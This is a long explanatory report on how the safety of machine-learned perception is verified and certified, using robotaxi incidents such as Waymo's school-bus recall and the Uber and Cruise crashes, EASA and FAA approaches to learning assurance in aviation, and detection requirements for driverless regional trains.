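The fourth takes the longest. If the cars had passed one bus in 1,000 before the correction, a tenfold improvement would bring the rate down to 1 in 10,000. Showing with 95% confidence that the new rate is below that would take 30,000 encounters without a violation, or ten weeks at 3,000 encounters a week. The four-hour test in the car park could have exposed a frequent error, but even 100 successful encounters would only show, with the same confidence, that the failure rate is below about 3%.

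A remedy can also fix a fault completely without removing the hazard. Waymo's correction stopped the car from prioritizing clearing the way over waiting for the bus. The hazard, driving past a stopped bus, can also happen if the car misreads the lights or a remote assistant gives a wrong answer. Tests built around the first cause would not find the other two. All 12 citations linked to the recalled fault date from before the rollout ended, which is consistent with a successful repair, but Waymo decided which citations to link to that fault.

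School buses are an unusually good case for checking whether a software update helped, because Austin's cameras record violations independently of Waymo. Outsiders could make that check if Waymo published the number of bus encounters and violations for each software version. Testing Waymo's claim to be better than human drivers also requires such figures. Austin had issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles, compared with 24 to Waymo, but these totals do not show how often each group met a stopped bus.

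The district's police instead compared Waymo with human drivers cited in the first semester, about 98% of whom did not receive a second citation, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Waymo, because its fleet meets far more buses than any single driver does. But it is reasonable to expect a citation to change a fleet's driving more than a person's, because the company can correct all its cars at once.

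A restriction on where or when the cars drive is much easier to verify than a change in their behaviour. In June 2026 Waymo recalled software that could let a car enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. It restricted motorway driving while it developed a remedy, according to a recall notice from NHTSA. A regulator can check compliance from position records. A pause during school hours would have been just as easy to check, but it would have removed the service when many people want a taxi.

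### Tempe, San Francisco and the view through glare

Three other cases involve different failures. In the first, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, on the night of 18 March 2018 as she pushed her bicycle across a road. According to the NTSB's 2019 final report, the software first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away and travelling at about 70 km/h. With the braking assumed in the first section, the car could have stopped in under 40 metres.

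The system changed its classification of the pedestrian several times, between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily across the road. It also did not allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but a rule meant to prevent needless braking delayed its response by a further second.

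The link between classification, tracking and prediction failed. Counting missed detections would not have revealed this problem, because the sensors reported something at the pedestrian's position throughout. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the failure to monitor the road by the safety driver, who was watching a video on her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors.

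Uber later replayed the sensor data through revised software, which classified Herzberg as a pedestrian about 88 metres away and would have braked in time. This test of the correction was necessary, but the engineers already knew what the software had to detect, so the result does not show how it would respond to a different person pushing a different object.

In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but ran over her and stopped. It then pulled towards the kerb, dragging her about six metres. An engineering analysis by the consultancy Exponent, published by Cruise in January 2024, found that the system had mistaken the collision for a side impact and had lost track of the woman. Pulling over would have been sensible after a minor side impact, but here the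 only safe action was to stay still.

Cruise recalled 950 cars to correct how they respond to a collision. It estimated that without the correction, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might recur once in 10 to 100 million miles. By the rule of three, Cruise would have needed to drive 30 to 300 million miles without such a crash to show that the correction had lowered the rate, so nearly all the evidence for it had to come from simulation and staged tests. Regulators also depend on the company to describe the incident honestly. Cruise's report to NHTSA left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian, and the company later accepted a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report. California suspended its driverless permits in 2023.

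Tesla's system, marketed as Full Self-Driving, requires the driver to supervise it at all times and uses cameras without lidar or radar. In October 2024 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.4 million Teslas after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The agency is examining whether the software detects when its cameras cannot see well enough and warns the driver in time. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million vehicles, the stage at which it decides whether to seek a recall. NHTSA has not established that the camera-only design caused the crashes. But if glare blinds the cameras, the car has no other kind of sensor to fall back on, and the same light may dazzle the driver.

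### What the crash rates show

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers Kristofer Kusano, John Scanlon and colleagues, compares how often Waymo's cars and human drivers crash, which individual cases cannot show. It covers driving without a human driver up to the end of January 2025. The researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For the human benchmark, they used police-reported crashes of similar vehicles on similar roads in the same areas, adjusted for unreported injuries.

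Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes overall than the benchmark for all three outcomes: any reported injury, a deployed airbag, and a suspected serious injury or worse. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% less frequent (95% confidence interval 87 to 99%) and airbag crashes were 91% less frequent (76 to 98%). Injury crashes involving pedestrians were 92% less frequent. The researchers did not find Waymo significantly worse in any of the 11 crash types.

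NPR reports that, as of December 2025, Waymo claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries and 92% fewer with injured pedestrians. NPR adds that analyses by the technology site Ars Technica and the newsletter Understanding AI support the claim that Waymo's cars are safer than human drivers.

Insurance claims provide a partly separate check. In a 2024 study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, Waymo's cars had two bodily injury claims in 25.3 million miles, compared with about 26 expected from human drivers. The reduction was still about 90% when the human benchmark included only recent car models, which partly addresses the objection that the average benchmark contains many old cars. The benchmark still includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful and competent driver, the standard in the UN rules, is harder to beat than the average in either study.

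Waymo employees wrote the first study, and the company supplied its mileage, although outsiders can inspect the crash reports. Koopman's criticism of mileage evidence also applies, because the figures combine many software versions and the latest one has the shortest record. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars have caused fewer injuries than human drivers in the places where they have driven, but much weaker that they cause fewer deaths. At the American death rate that the RAND researchers used, human drivers would average about two fatal events in 200 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous would still have about an 11% chance of covering that distance without one.

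### A good average and a bad habit

An automated fleet can have a low crash rate and still have a persistent fault, because an average gives little weight to rare situations. Suppose that over the same distance, human drivers have 400 injury crashes and the fleet has 80, a reduction of 80%. If human drivers would injure an average of 0.1 children near school buses over that distance and the fleet injures one, the fleet is ten times as dangerous near school buses. Yet correcting the fault entirely would lower the fleet's total only from 80 to 79, a reduction of 80.25% compared with human drivers.

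The school-bus violations do not appear in the crash statistics because none of them led to a collision, but they are still evidence of danger. The stop arm protects children who may run out from behind the bus, and a car that passes it has to detect them in time. Waymo pointed out in its recall filing that the cars' ability to detect and avoid people remained fully functional as they passed. That ability lowers the risk, but stopping for the bus would protect the children even if the car failed to detect them.

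The two kinds of evidence are also useful for different decisions. If the average figures are right, replacing all of Waymo's cars with human-driven ones would probably lead to more injuries. That is a good argument against a general ban, but it is of little help in deciding whether the cars should drive near schools at the start of the school day.

### The child in Santa Monica

A collision on 23 January 2026 shows how much a comparison between an automated car and a human driver depends on the moment chosen as its starting point. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing near her school in Santa Monica, California, and ran into the road between that car and the large SUV stopped ahead of it. A Waymo car coming the other way at 17 mph (27 km/h) braked but hit her, and she reported minor injuries. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone ended only about 12 metres before the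 point of collision, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

Waymo said that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). This comparison assumes that the human driver approaches at the same speed as the car did, and compares how well each brakes once the child appears.

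In its investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), NHTSA asks whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the children nearby. A careful driver might have slowed down before seeing the girl.

A simplified calculation suggests that Waymo's car would have stopped before reaching her if it had approached at 15 mph instead of 17 and braked equally hard from the same point. At constant braking force, the distance needed to slow down is proportional to the difference between the squares of the starting and final speeds. Slowing from 17 to 6 mph takes 17² − 6² = 253 units of distance, while stopping from 15 mph takes 15² = 225. The calculation does not show that the car broke a speed limit or that most people would have driven more slowly. Waymo's claim about braking could be correct even if investigators find that the car should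 have approached the queue more slowly.

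## How do aviation regulators treat learned components?

Aviation authorities judge a learned component largely by how its makers developed and tested it, as they do with conventional software. This is because a new aircraft design needs a certificate before it carries passengers, so its maker cannot start by collecting millions of miles while regulators watch the results, as a robotaxi company can.

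EASA, the European regulator, calls the additional work for learned components "learning assurance". The definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote covers all planned and systematic actions that show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The finished component must also meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, withstand disturbances, and generalise to inputs that were not in its training data.

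### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw the conventional development process as a V, with requirements leading down to the code and tests leading back up to the whole system. In 2020 EASA and Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera systems for aircraft, adapted this process to neural networks in a joint study. EASA (2021) describes the resulting W-shaped process as an essential finding.

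The W is two Vs side by side. The first leads down to training the network and back up to testing the trained model. The second leads down to the version that runs on the aircraft's computer and back up to testing that version. The steps below show how this would work for a network that finds the runway in pictures from a forward-facing camera.

1. Engineers define the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component. EASA keeps this separate from the conditions for the whole system, which it calls the operational domain. The system's conditions might be daylight and at least five kilometres of visibility. The component's ODD has to be more detailed because it also guides the choice of data, so it might add the angle of the sun, the colour of the runway and its smallest size in the picture.
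2. They collect and label pictures, check that these cover the ODD, and keep separate sets for training and testing. If the ODD includes wet runways, the data must include them too.
3. They train the network and record the data, settings and software versions, so that an auditor can trace the finished model back to its origins.
4. They test the trained model on independent pictures, including disturbed ones, and estimate how far its performance in operation may differ from the test result. If it falls short, they return to the data or the training.
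5. They convert the model to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not made it worse.
6. They test the converted model on the aircraft's computer, check that it answers in time, and then verify the component's original requirements.

If the maker later changes the processor, the earlier approval does not carry over automatically, and engineers must work out which of these steps to repeat. EASA also prefers evidence about the finished model over trust in the training software. The maker has to qualify that software only if it wants certification credit for it.

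EASA sets objectives for each step but does not prescribe methods. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026) propose methods for the first step. They list each condition in a table with its range and distribution, and trace it back to the conditions of the whole system. For a collision-avoidance system, this produced a more detailed ODD than others had defined for the same use. But they acknowledge that their framework meets only some of EASA's objectives, and leave open how developers should meet the rest.

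EASA had already commissioned the Machine Learning Application Approval project (MLEAP) to find methods for the hardest objectives. According to EASA, the project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with 1.475 million euros of EU money. Airbus Protect, the French testing laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis examined whether data are representative and whether a model generalises and is robust. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that they assessed methods on aviation examples and proposed a development pipeline that follows the W-shaped process. Two years later, Werner and colleagues still described the choice of tools and methods as open, so MLEAP evidently did not settle that choice.

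### Assistance, teaming and advanced automation

In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) also sorts systems into four levels by how they share work with people. The runway examples in the table are illustrative.

| Level | Relationship with the human user | Runway example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system gathers or analyses information without a direct user or a link to decisions | Software sorts landing videos for later research |
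| 1 | It assists a person who decides and acts | A display outlines the runway for the pilot |
| 2 | It cooperates with people and can decide or act under their oversight | It steers the approach while the pilot supervises |
| 3 | It operates with little or no human intervention | It lands an aircraft with no pilot on board |

These levels differ from the car industry's scale and from the development assurance level (DAL). The AI level describes who decides, while the DAL reflects how bad a failure would be, so a Level 1 display can still be dangerous. In 2017 an Air Canada crew approaching San Francisco at night lined up with a taxiway where four airliners were waiting, and climbed away just in time. A display that outlined the runway might have warned them sooner, but if it outlined the taxiway by mistake, it could lead another crew into the same error.

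EASA accepts that putting a person "in the loop" is not enough. It asks whether the user's role is realistic in abnormal situations and whether the user can override the system and recover from an error. It also calls for explanations suited to the person receiving them. An auditor may need to know which parts of the image influenced the network, while a pilot on final approach has time for little more than a warning that the guidance is unreliable.

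### A camera that looks for the runway

Many small airports have no radio landing aids, and satellite signals can fail or suffer interference. A camera could give a pilot or autopilot another source of guidance. The 2020 study by EASA and Daedalean, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks*, used camera-based landing guidance as its main example.

The network in that study takes a colour image reduced to 512 by 512 pixels and returns a score for whether a runway is present, along with the positions of the runway's four corners. Conventional software then combines the results from successive images to calculate the aircraft's position relative to the runway. Combining the results smooths out brief errors but not persistent ones.

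The simplest measure of the network's error is the average distance between the reported and true runway corners, but it can hide the mistakes that matter. Suppose the corners are half a pixel off in 999 pictures, and in one more picture the network marks a parallel taxiway 50 pixels away. The average rises only from 0.5 to about 0.55 pixels.

An error of one pixel also corresponds to a shorter distance as the aircraft approaches the runway. If each pixel covers a tenth of a degree, a runway 30 metres wide is about six pixels across at a distance of three kilometres, and an error of one pixel corresponds to about 5 metres. At 500 metres, the same error corresponds to less than 1 metre. A useful measure therefore counts the images in which the error exceeds what the aircraft can tolerate at that distance.

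**Bounding the gap between test and operation.** In 2021 EASA named generalisation as the main challenge, in a passage that Aviation Today's *EASA awaits industry feedback initial regulatory guidance machine learning algorithms aircraft systems* (2021) quotes. Its guidance asks applicants for a generalisation bound, a figure for how far the error rate in operation may lie from the measured one. For a finished network and n independent test pictures, the inequality used earlier for the taxiing aircraft gives such a bound:

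|operational error rate − test error rate| ≤ √( ln(2/δ) / (2n) ), with probability at least 1 − δ

With 100,000 test pictures and δ = 0.001, the bound is about 0.006. If the network is wrong on 1% of the test pictures, its true error rate is unlikely to exceed 1.6%.

The bound is looser if a developer measures error on the training pictures instead of separate test pictures. Training selects a network because it does well on those pictures, so the bound has to hold for every network that training could have selected. If there are M of them, ln(2/δ) becomes ln(2M/δ). A network with a million weights, each stored in eight bits, has 2^8,000,000 possible versions. With 100,000 training pictures the bound is then about 5.3, and since no error rate can exceed 1, it places no limit on the error rate. Researchers have found tighter theoretical bounds for some networks. Bezzecchi and colleagues say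 that in practice applicants typically combine theory with extensive tests on varied data.

Even the useful version of the bound assumes that the pictures are independent. If the 100,000 test pictures come from 500 approaches, and the network tends to get a whole approach right or wrong, the effective sample size is closer to 500. The bound then grows to almost 0.09, so a measured error rate of 1% is compatible with a true error rate of nearly 10%.

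**Recognising unfamiliar pictures.** The bound also assumes that pictures in operation resemble the test pictures, so the design needs an out-of-distribution monitor to reject unfamiliar ones. As described earlier, three such monitors together caught only about half of the network's errors on runway pictures.

A monitor that checks pictures one at a time also cannot detect that a familiar condition has become more common. Suppose the network errs on 1% of dry runways and 5% of wet ones. If 5% of the test runways were wet, the overall error rate in testing is 1.2%. At an airport where 40% of landings are on a wet runway, the rate is 2.6%, although no single picture looks unusual. To detect this change, the operator would have to track the mix of conditions over many flights.

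According to EASA, the 2020 study showed that using neural networks in safety-critical applications is feasible. A second study, completed in 2021 after ten months, covered questions the first had left out: how to implement the model on the aircraft, what explanations to provide, and how to include a network in the safety assessment of a complete system. EASA used findings from both studies in its first guidance.

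Daedalean's engineers also wrote a study for the FAA, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*. It examined whether a system with a camera as its only external sensor could serve as a backup for landing small aircraft when satellite navigation fails, and whether the W-shaped process could form part of a certification policy. It covered only landings on hard runways by day in good visibility. The studies are good evidence that engineers can carry out the process, but weaker evidence that it is sufficient, because Daedalean helped design it and hoped to certify its own products with it.

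### Where the European rules stand

A company applying today works from guidance and drafts, because the binding requirements for AI are unfinished.

| Document | Scope | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EASA Concept Paper, Issue 2 | Levels 1 and 2 | Guidance, published in March 2024 |
| EASA Concept Paper, proposed Issue 03 | Adds Level 3 and further techniques | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
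| NPA 2025-07 | General requirements for Levels 1 and 2 | Comments closed in March 2026, final text pending |
| Second EASA rule proposal | Applies the general requirements to separate fields of aviation | Planned for 2026, still to come in September |
| ED-324/ARP6983 | Industry standard for development, up to DAL C | Draft, with a target date of 31 December 2026 |

Issue 2 of the concept paper refined the guidance on learning assurance and added human–AI teaming, in which a system may make decisions under human oversight (EASA (2024)). In June, EASA (2026) opened the proposed Issue 03 for ten weeks of comments. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules and knowledge. It also explores Level 3 systems whose human user is remote or absent.

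EASA consults on future rules through notices of proposed amendment (NPAs). NPA 2025-07, published on 10 November 2025, proposes detailed specifications for AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It covers supervised learning, which uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns without labels, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*. On 10 September 2026, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that EASA had not yet published its responses to comments on the proposal.

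Until the rules are final, EASA handles each application through special conditions and certification review items, which record the extra requirements for one project. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA bases these documents on the concept papers. At first it will accept only networks that have finished learning before they enter service, and none at DAL A or B. Applicants also cannot claim a lower DAL just because the network is a small part of a larger system.

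ED-324/ARP6983 is meant to supply the detailed engineering process. The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE International had aimed to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still lists it as a draft. A first ballot at SAE produced about 1,800 comments, which may explain the delay.

The first issue of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) covers only supervised learning that stops before deployment, and it leaves out information security and human factors. For a runway detector, this means it does not address what happens if somebody paints misleading marks on the ground, or whether a pilot will notice that the detector has outlined the wrong runway. Separate groups are working on both subjects. EUROCAE expects worked examples and other supporting material only in June 2027, so the first users of the standard may have to interpret it without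 them.

### The FAA starts with individual projects

The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* proposes keeping the existing certification process and adding new methods only where the old ones clearly fail. The applicant and the agency agree on each new method in an issue paper, which records the problem and how the applicant will show compliance. Broader standards are supposed to follow from these cases. Bezzecchi and colleagues call this "applications-first", in contrast to Europe's "standards-first" approach.

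The roadmap separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which change in use, and addresses learned systems first. It suggests gaining experience where less is at stake, such as on experimental aircraft, drones or cargo flights. It also warns against describing AI as if it were a person, because responsibility must remain with the people who design and build it.

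The American approach can produce an approval sooner, as the agreement with Collins Aerospace on its cruising-altitude adviser suggests. But that adviser's network imitates a known calculation, so the agreement offers little guidance for networks that interpret images. Under the European approach, companies get a list of objectives in advance, but they may spend years preparing for requirements that EASA then changes. Both authorities start with fixed networks in less critical functions, so the difference matters less for a company's first product than for later ones.

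American researchers do not consider the technical problem solved either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes. It finds that both still need significant advances for safety-critical use.

### How the EU AI Act reaches aircraft, cars and trains

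The EU's AI Act treats AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. All of the Act's high-risk obligations apply directly to medical devices and toys. For motor vehicles, civil aviation and rail systems, the Act relies instead on each sector's own legislation, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

Article 108 of the AI Act amends the EU's basic aviation regulation, and neighbouring articles amend the laws on car approval and railway interoperability. When the European Commission writes detailed rules for AI safety components under these laws, it must take into account the Act's requirements on risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

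The maker of a pedestrian detector for cars therefore does not need a separate AI Act assessment, but must meet whatever the car rules come to require. Aviation has moved furthest, since EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to the Act. The EU has postponed the obligations for AI safety components in regulated products to 2 August 2028, but for cars, aircraft and trains, the date their own rules adopt the requirements matters more. This arrangement avoids two competing approvals for one vehicle, but the same kind of network may have to meet different requirements in a car and in a train, even within the EU.

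### Flight trials without an approval

Aircraft have landed with the help of cameras and trained networks for several years. Airbus finished its ATTOL project in 2020 after more than 500 test flights with an A350. About 450 of these flights collected video for developing the software, and six each included five automatic take-offs and landings. By the rule of three, 30 successful landings show only that the failure rate is below about 10%.

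Daedalean has tested its landing guidance in an Eclipse jet and in a trial with the manufacturer Leonardo. AIN's *AI and sensors set boost situational awareness* (2025) describes the Leonardo trial. Daedalean's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told Alex Scerri in a 2025 interview that in another test, a Bell OH-58 helicopter flew a closed circuit of 70 nautical miles (130 kilometres) without satellite navigation. It found its position from the terrain and finished with optical landing guidance, he said.

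Approval has taken much longer than Daedalean expected. In an early roadmap, the company planned to have traffic detection and landing guidance certified at DAL C in 2023, then upgraded to DAL B a year later for emergency landings under the system's direct control. By June 2025 its traffic detector, which looks for other aircraft, had passed two of four audits with the FAA and EASA. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (2025) reported that the company expected DAL C certification by the end of that year. In October 2025, the American pilots' association AOPA wrote that no authority had yet certified a safety-critical AI technology for civil aviation.

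Dubois reported in *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* that EASA might first approve a system that warns of runway overruns, and then one that detects traffic. As of October 2026, neither authority appears to have announced certifying any learned perception function for a civil aircraft, at DAL C or any other level. The Collins adviser at DAL D does not count, because it calculates an altitude from flight data and does not interpret the surroundings.

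Airbus is still developing vision-based landing. Its *Computer vision automated landing and embedded AI for tomorrows cockpits* (2026) presents embedded AI as a possible additional safety net, and stresses that onboard computing power is limited and that every line of code must be fully visible. Reading the code reveals little about a trained network, but automatic landing is possible without one. Garmin's emergency Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, uses satellite navigation and other conventional equipment to land a small aircraft if the pilot becomes incapacitated.

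### Low criticality first, and the missing billion hours

Starting with less critical functions is cautious and also has a technical advantage. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) compares existing aviation standards with the way engineers develop networks, and argues that a low-criticality system can meet all the objectives that apply to it, under certain assumptions about its development. The main reason is that the standards require less at DAL D. At that level, DO-178C does not require developers to measure code coverage or check the code against detailed requirements, two of the steps that don't work for a trained network.

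The NASA researcher Natasha Neogi (2023) recommended starting with simple tasks that do not affect safety, then considering functions with clear requirements, a way to check the answer and a way to intervene if it is wrong. A runway outline on a pilot's display meets these conditions in good visibility, because the pilot can compare it with the view through the window. In fog the pilot cannot make this comparison, so the function becomes much more critical even though the network has not changed.

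The permitted failure rates are also a reason for this order. For large aeroplanes, the FAA's guidance allows a major failure condition, the class that usually leads to DAL C, to occur about once in 100,000 flight hours. By the rule of three, 300,000 failure-free hours would support that figure. For a catastrophic failure condition, where the limit is 10⁻⁹ per hour, it would take three billion failure-free hours. If flights last about an hour on average, that is three billion landings, or roughly 80 years of the world's airline traffic.

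Critics of learning assurance object that no list of process objectives fills this gap. In *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, Pai (2023) wrote that the coming standard is meant to give guidance on process assurance. A developer can define the ODD, document every picture and verify the converted model, and still have a network that misplaces the runway in 1% of pictures.

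Confidence in conventional software also rests on how engineers build and check it, so defenders can fairly reply that DO-178C does not demonstrate 10⁻⁹ either. But checking achieves more in conventional software than in a learned network. A reviewer who corrects the comparison in the door-lock program from the second section corrects it for every speed, whereas a tester who finds one misplaced runway learns little about the next. Everybody involved also expects the finished network to make some mistakes.

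The group drafting ED-324/ARP6983 has not fully reconciled these views. Its 2025 presentation treats a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, but it also equates safety in machine learning with performance thresholds and the acceptance of some errors. A network can be "correct" in this sense and still be wrong on a permitted share of images. The safety assessment of the whole aircraft then has to show that those errors do not cause a dangerous landing more often than allowed, which requires a measured error rate per approach.

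Service at DAL C could supply part of that evidence if the aircraft record both what the network reported and where the runway really was. Otherwise, when a pilot ignores a wrong outline, there is no record of the error. If 1,000 aircraft each made 500 recorded landings a year with the same version of the network, a year without a dangerous error would put the rate of such errors below about 6 × 10⁻⁶ per landing. That limit would be good support for an advisory function, but it is 6,000 times the rate that an aircraft landing by camera alone would have to meet.

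## What must a driverless train on an open line detect, and how could that be approved?

Driverless metros run without learned perception because their builders keep people and objects off the track. The line runs in a tunnel, on a viaduct or behind fences, and doors or sensors guard the platform edge. The signalling system keeps the trains apart.

Protecting thousands of kilometres of regional line in the same way and replacing every level crossing with a bridge would be extremely expensive. A driverless regional train therefore needs a substitute for the driver's eyes. In *safe.trAIn*, a presentation on a German research project led by Siemens, Zeller (2025) assumes that only machine learning can currently provide one.

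Railways describe automation in grades, which Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn*, an article by a research institute in the project, sets out roughly as follows.

| Grade of automation | Who drives | Who watches an open track |
|---|---|---|
| GoA 0 | The driver, on sight, without automation | The driver |
| GoA 1 | The driver, with technical help such as brake control | The driver |
| GoA 2 | The train, between one stop and the next; the driver starts it and works the doors | The driver |
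| GoA 3 | The train; an attendant works the doors and can take over | The train |
| GoA 4 | The train, with no operating staff on board; a control centre can intervene | The train |

The difficult step is from GoA 2 to GoA 3, because it removes the person at the front window. *Standardisation Considerations for Autonomous Train Control* reports that the mining company Rio Tinto has run unmanned ore trains over a 1,500-kilometre network since 2019, after ten years of work. That network is unfenced, but it crosses a remote part of Australia where trains rarely meet anyone, whereas regional trains in Europe run through towns.

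### Seeing a person 800 metres away

Steel wheels grip steel rails poorly, so a train brakes far more gently than a car. Suppose a regional train travels at 120 km/h, or 33.3 metres a second, and slows at 0.7 metres per second squared, a tenth of the braking assumed for the car in the first section. Its stopping distance is:

v² / (2a) = 33.3² / (2 × 0.7) ≈ 800 metres

Each second of delay before the brakes act adds 33 metres to the stopping distance. To stop in time, the train must recognise a person at that distance. If its camera has 4,000 pixels across a 30-degree field of view, a person 1.8 metres tall appears about 17 pixels tall. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds. All the figures are illustrative, and real trains brake at different rates.

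| Speed | Stopping distance | Height of the person in the picture |
|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 34 m | 400 pixels |
| 60 km/h | 200 m | 69 pixels |
| 120 km/h | 800 m | 17 pixels |
| 160 km/h | 1,400 m | 10 pixels |
| 300 km/h | 5,000 m | 3 pixels |

The train must also work out whether the person is on the track or beside it, because it can't steer around anybody. At 800 metres, one pixel covers about 10 centimetres, and the two rails are only about 14 pixels apart. If the software misplaces the track by ten pixels, it misjudges the person's position relative to the track by a metre. A longer lens would put more pixels on both, but the track would leave its narrower view sooner in a curve. Sensors on the train also can't detect anything hidden behind a hillside. Where a curve limits the view to 300 metres, a train with these brakes could stop within that distance only if it were travelling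 at about 74 km/h or less.

Zeller's presentation gives the perception system two safety objectives. The system must detect heavy obstacles that could injure passengers in a collision, such as cars, trees, rocks, landslides and other trains, and it must detect people on the track, including workers, trespassers and children at play. *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains*, a 2025 review by the German engineers Thomas and Conrad, adds people standing so close to the track that the passing train's suction endangers them. It also lists avoiding unjustified emergency braking as a safety goal, which makes sense because passengers may be standing.

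### Matching the driver or preventing the collision

A human driver at 120 km/h often cannot stop a train in time to avoid a collision either. Engineers therefore disagree about whether the system must match a human driver or must prevent the collision.

How well drivers perform is uncertain, and Thomas and Conrad describe two conflicting estimates. A simple approach assumes that a driver makes one error per thousand hours, which would set a comparatively demanding target for the machine. But a 2024 statistical study of railway accidents by Lahneche and colleagues found that drivers have little chance of spotting obstacles and reacting in time. Even in good visibility, only 30% of collisions could be avoided. Thomas and Conrad conclude that engineers need to rethink using the driver as a benchmark. When they wrote, a German working group was drafting DIN SPEC 91516, a specification of human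 driving performance for this purpose.

A made-up example shows how far apart the two standards can be. In 100 cases, a person is in front of a train. In 60 of them, the person appears too late for any train to stop. The driver prevents 30 collisions in the other 40 cases. A system that detects 99% of those 40 people in time prevents about 40 collisions, about 10 more than the driver, but the train still hits the other 60 people.

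Supporters of driver equivalence can argue that the public already accepts this risk on today's railway, and that demanding more could block a system that saves lives. But people may not forgive a machine for an accident they would forgive a driver. According to Zeller's presentation, German operating rules already require the driver to protect the train from harm, while detecting people on the track is "probably needed for public acceptance".

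Haxthausen and colleagues note that a driver may also hear a rail break or feel that the train has taken a set of points too fast. A system that only matches the driver's eyesight would not detect these problems, so the railway would need other equipment, such as special trains that inspect the rails.

The safe.trAIn project set its target at "overall as good as driver" and put a number on it, based on an earlier German risk study and further analysis. The perception system may fail in 1% of the cases in which it is needed. Engineers call this the probability of failure on demand (PFD):

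PFD = 1 − recall, where recall = people and obstacles detected / all those present

The project chose a failure rate per demand because regional trains rarely meet obstacles. If a train meets one every 10,000 hours, a 1% probability of failure on demand (PFD) means one failure in a million hours. By the rule of three, 300 independent, representative encounters without a miss would support the 1% figure with 95% confidence. A simulator or a test track could supply that many, whereas the car's pedestrian detector in the third section needs 30 million.

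The requirement can be this lenient only while encounters are rare. If people take short cuts across a suburban line and a train meets one of them every 100 hours, the same system would miss someone once every 10,000 hours. The detection rate also means little without a stated distance, because a system that detects 99% of people, but only within 300 metres, cannot detect them in time to stop a train that needs 800 metres.

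### How Europe approves a railway system

European railway engineers base their safety evidence mainly on two CENELEC standards. EN 50126 describes a system's life cycle, from its definition and risk analysis to operation and disposal. EN 50129 specifies the safety case for signalling electronics, which must show that the maker managed quality and safety properly and that the design is technically safe.

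Neither specifies how much risk is acceptable. For a significant change to the railway, the EU's common safety method for risk assessment, Regulation 402/2013, covers that question. The company proposing the change identifies the hazards and shows that it controls each one according to at least one of three acceptance principles. Thomas and Conrad apply all three to learned perception.

- **Codes of practice.** The company follows rules that the industry already accepts for this hazard. For safety-critical learned components, no universally accepted rules exist in rail or elsewhere.
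- **Comparison with a reference system.** The company shows that its system is at least as safe as a similar one with a good record. Driverless metros are a poor match, because they run in a protected environment. The human driver is the other candidate, with the difficulties described above.
- **Explicit risk estimation.** The company analyses how often each dangerous event happens and how severe it is, then derives a limit. An analysis by Braband and colleagues (2023) assigned selected automated driving functions levels from SIL 1 up to SIL 3 in exceptional cases.

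The safe.trAIn target draws on the second and third principles. Zeller presents it as a comparison with a reference system, while Thomas and Conrad describe it as an extension of explicit risk estimation. A 2015 amendment to the regulation also gives numerical design targets. The strictest, 10⁻⁹ failures per operating hour, applies where a failure can lead directly to a catastrophic accident affecting many people. A maker could argue that this target does not apply to missed detections, because they cause an accident only if something is on the track. An assessor may disagree for a line with many busy level crossings.

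An independent assessment body then checks the company's risk assessment and writes a report. The EU Agency for Railways or a national authority uses this report, among other documents, to decide whether to authorise the vehicle.

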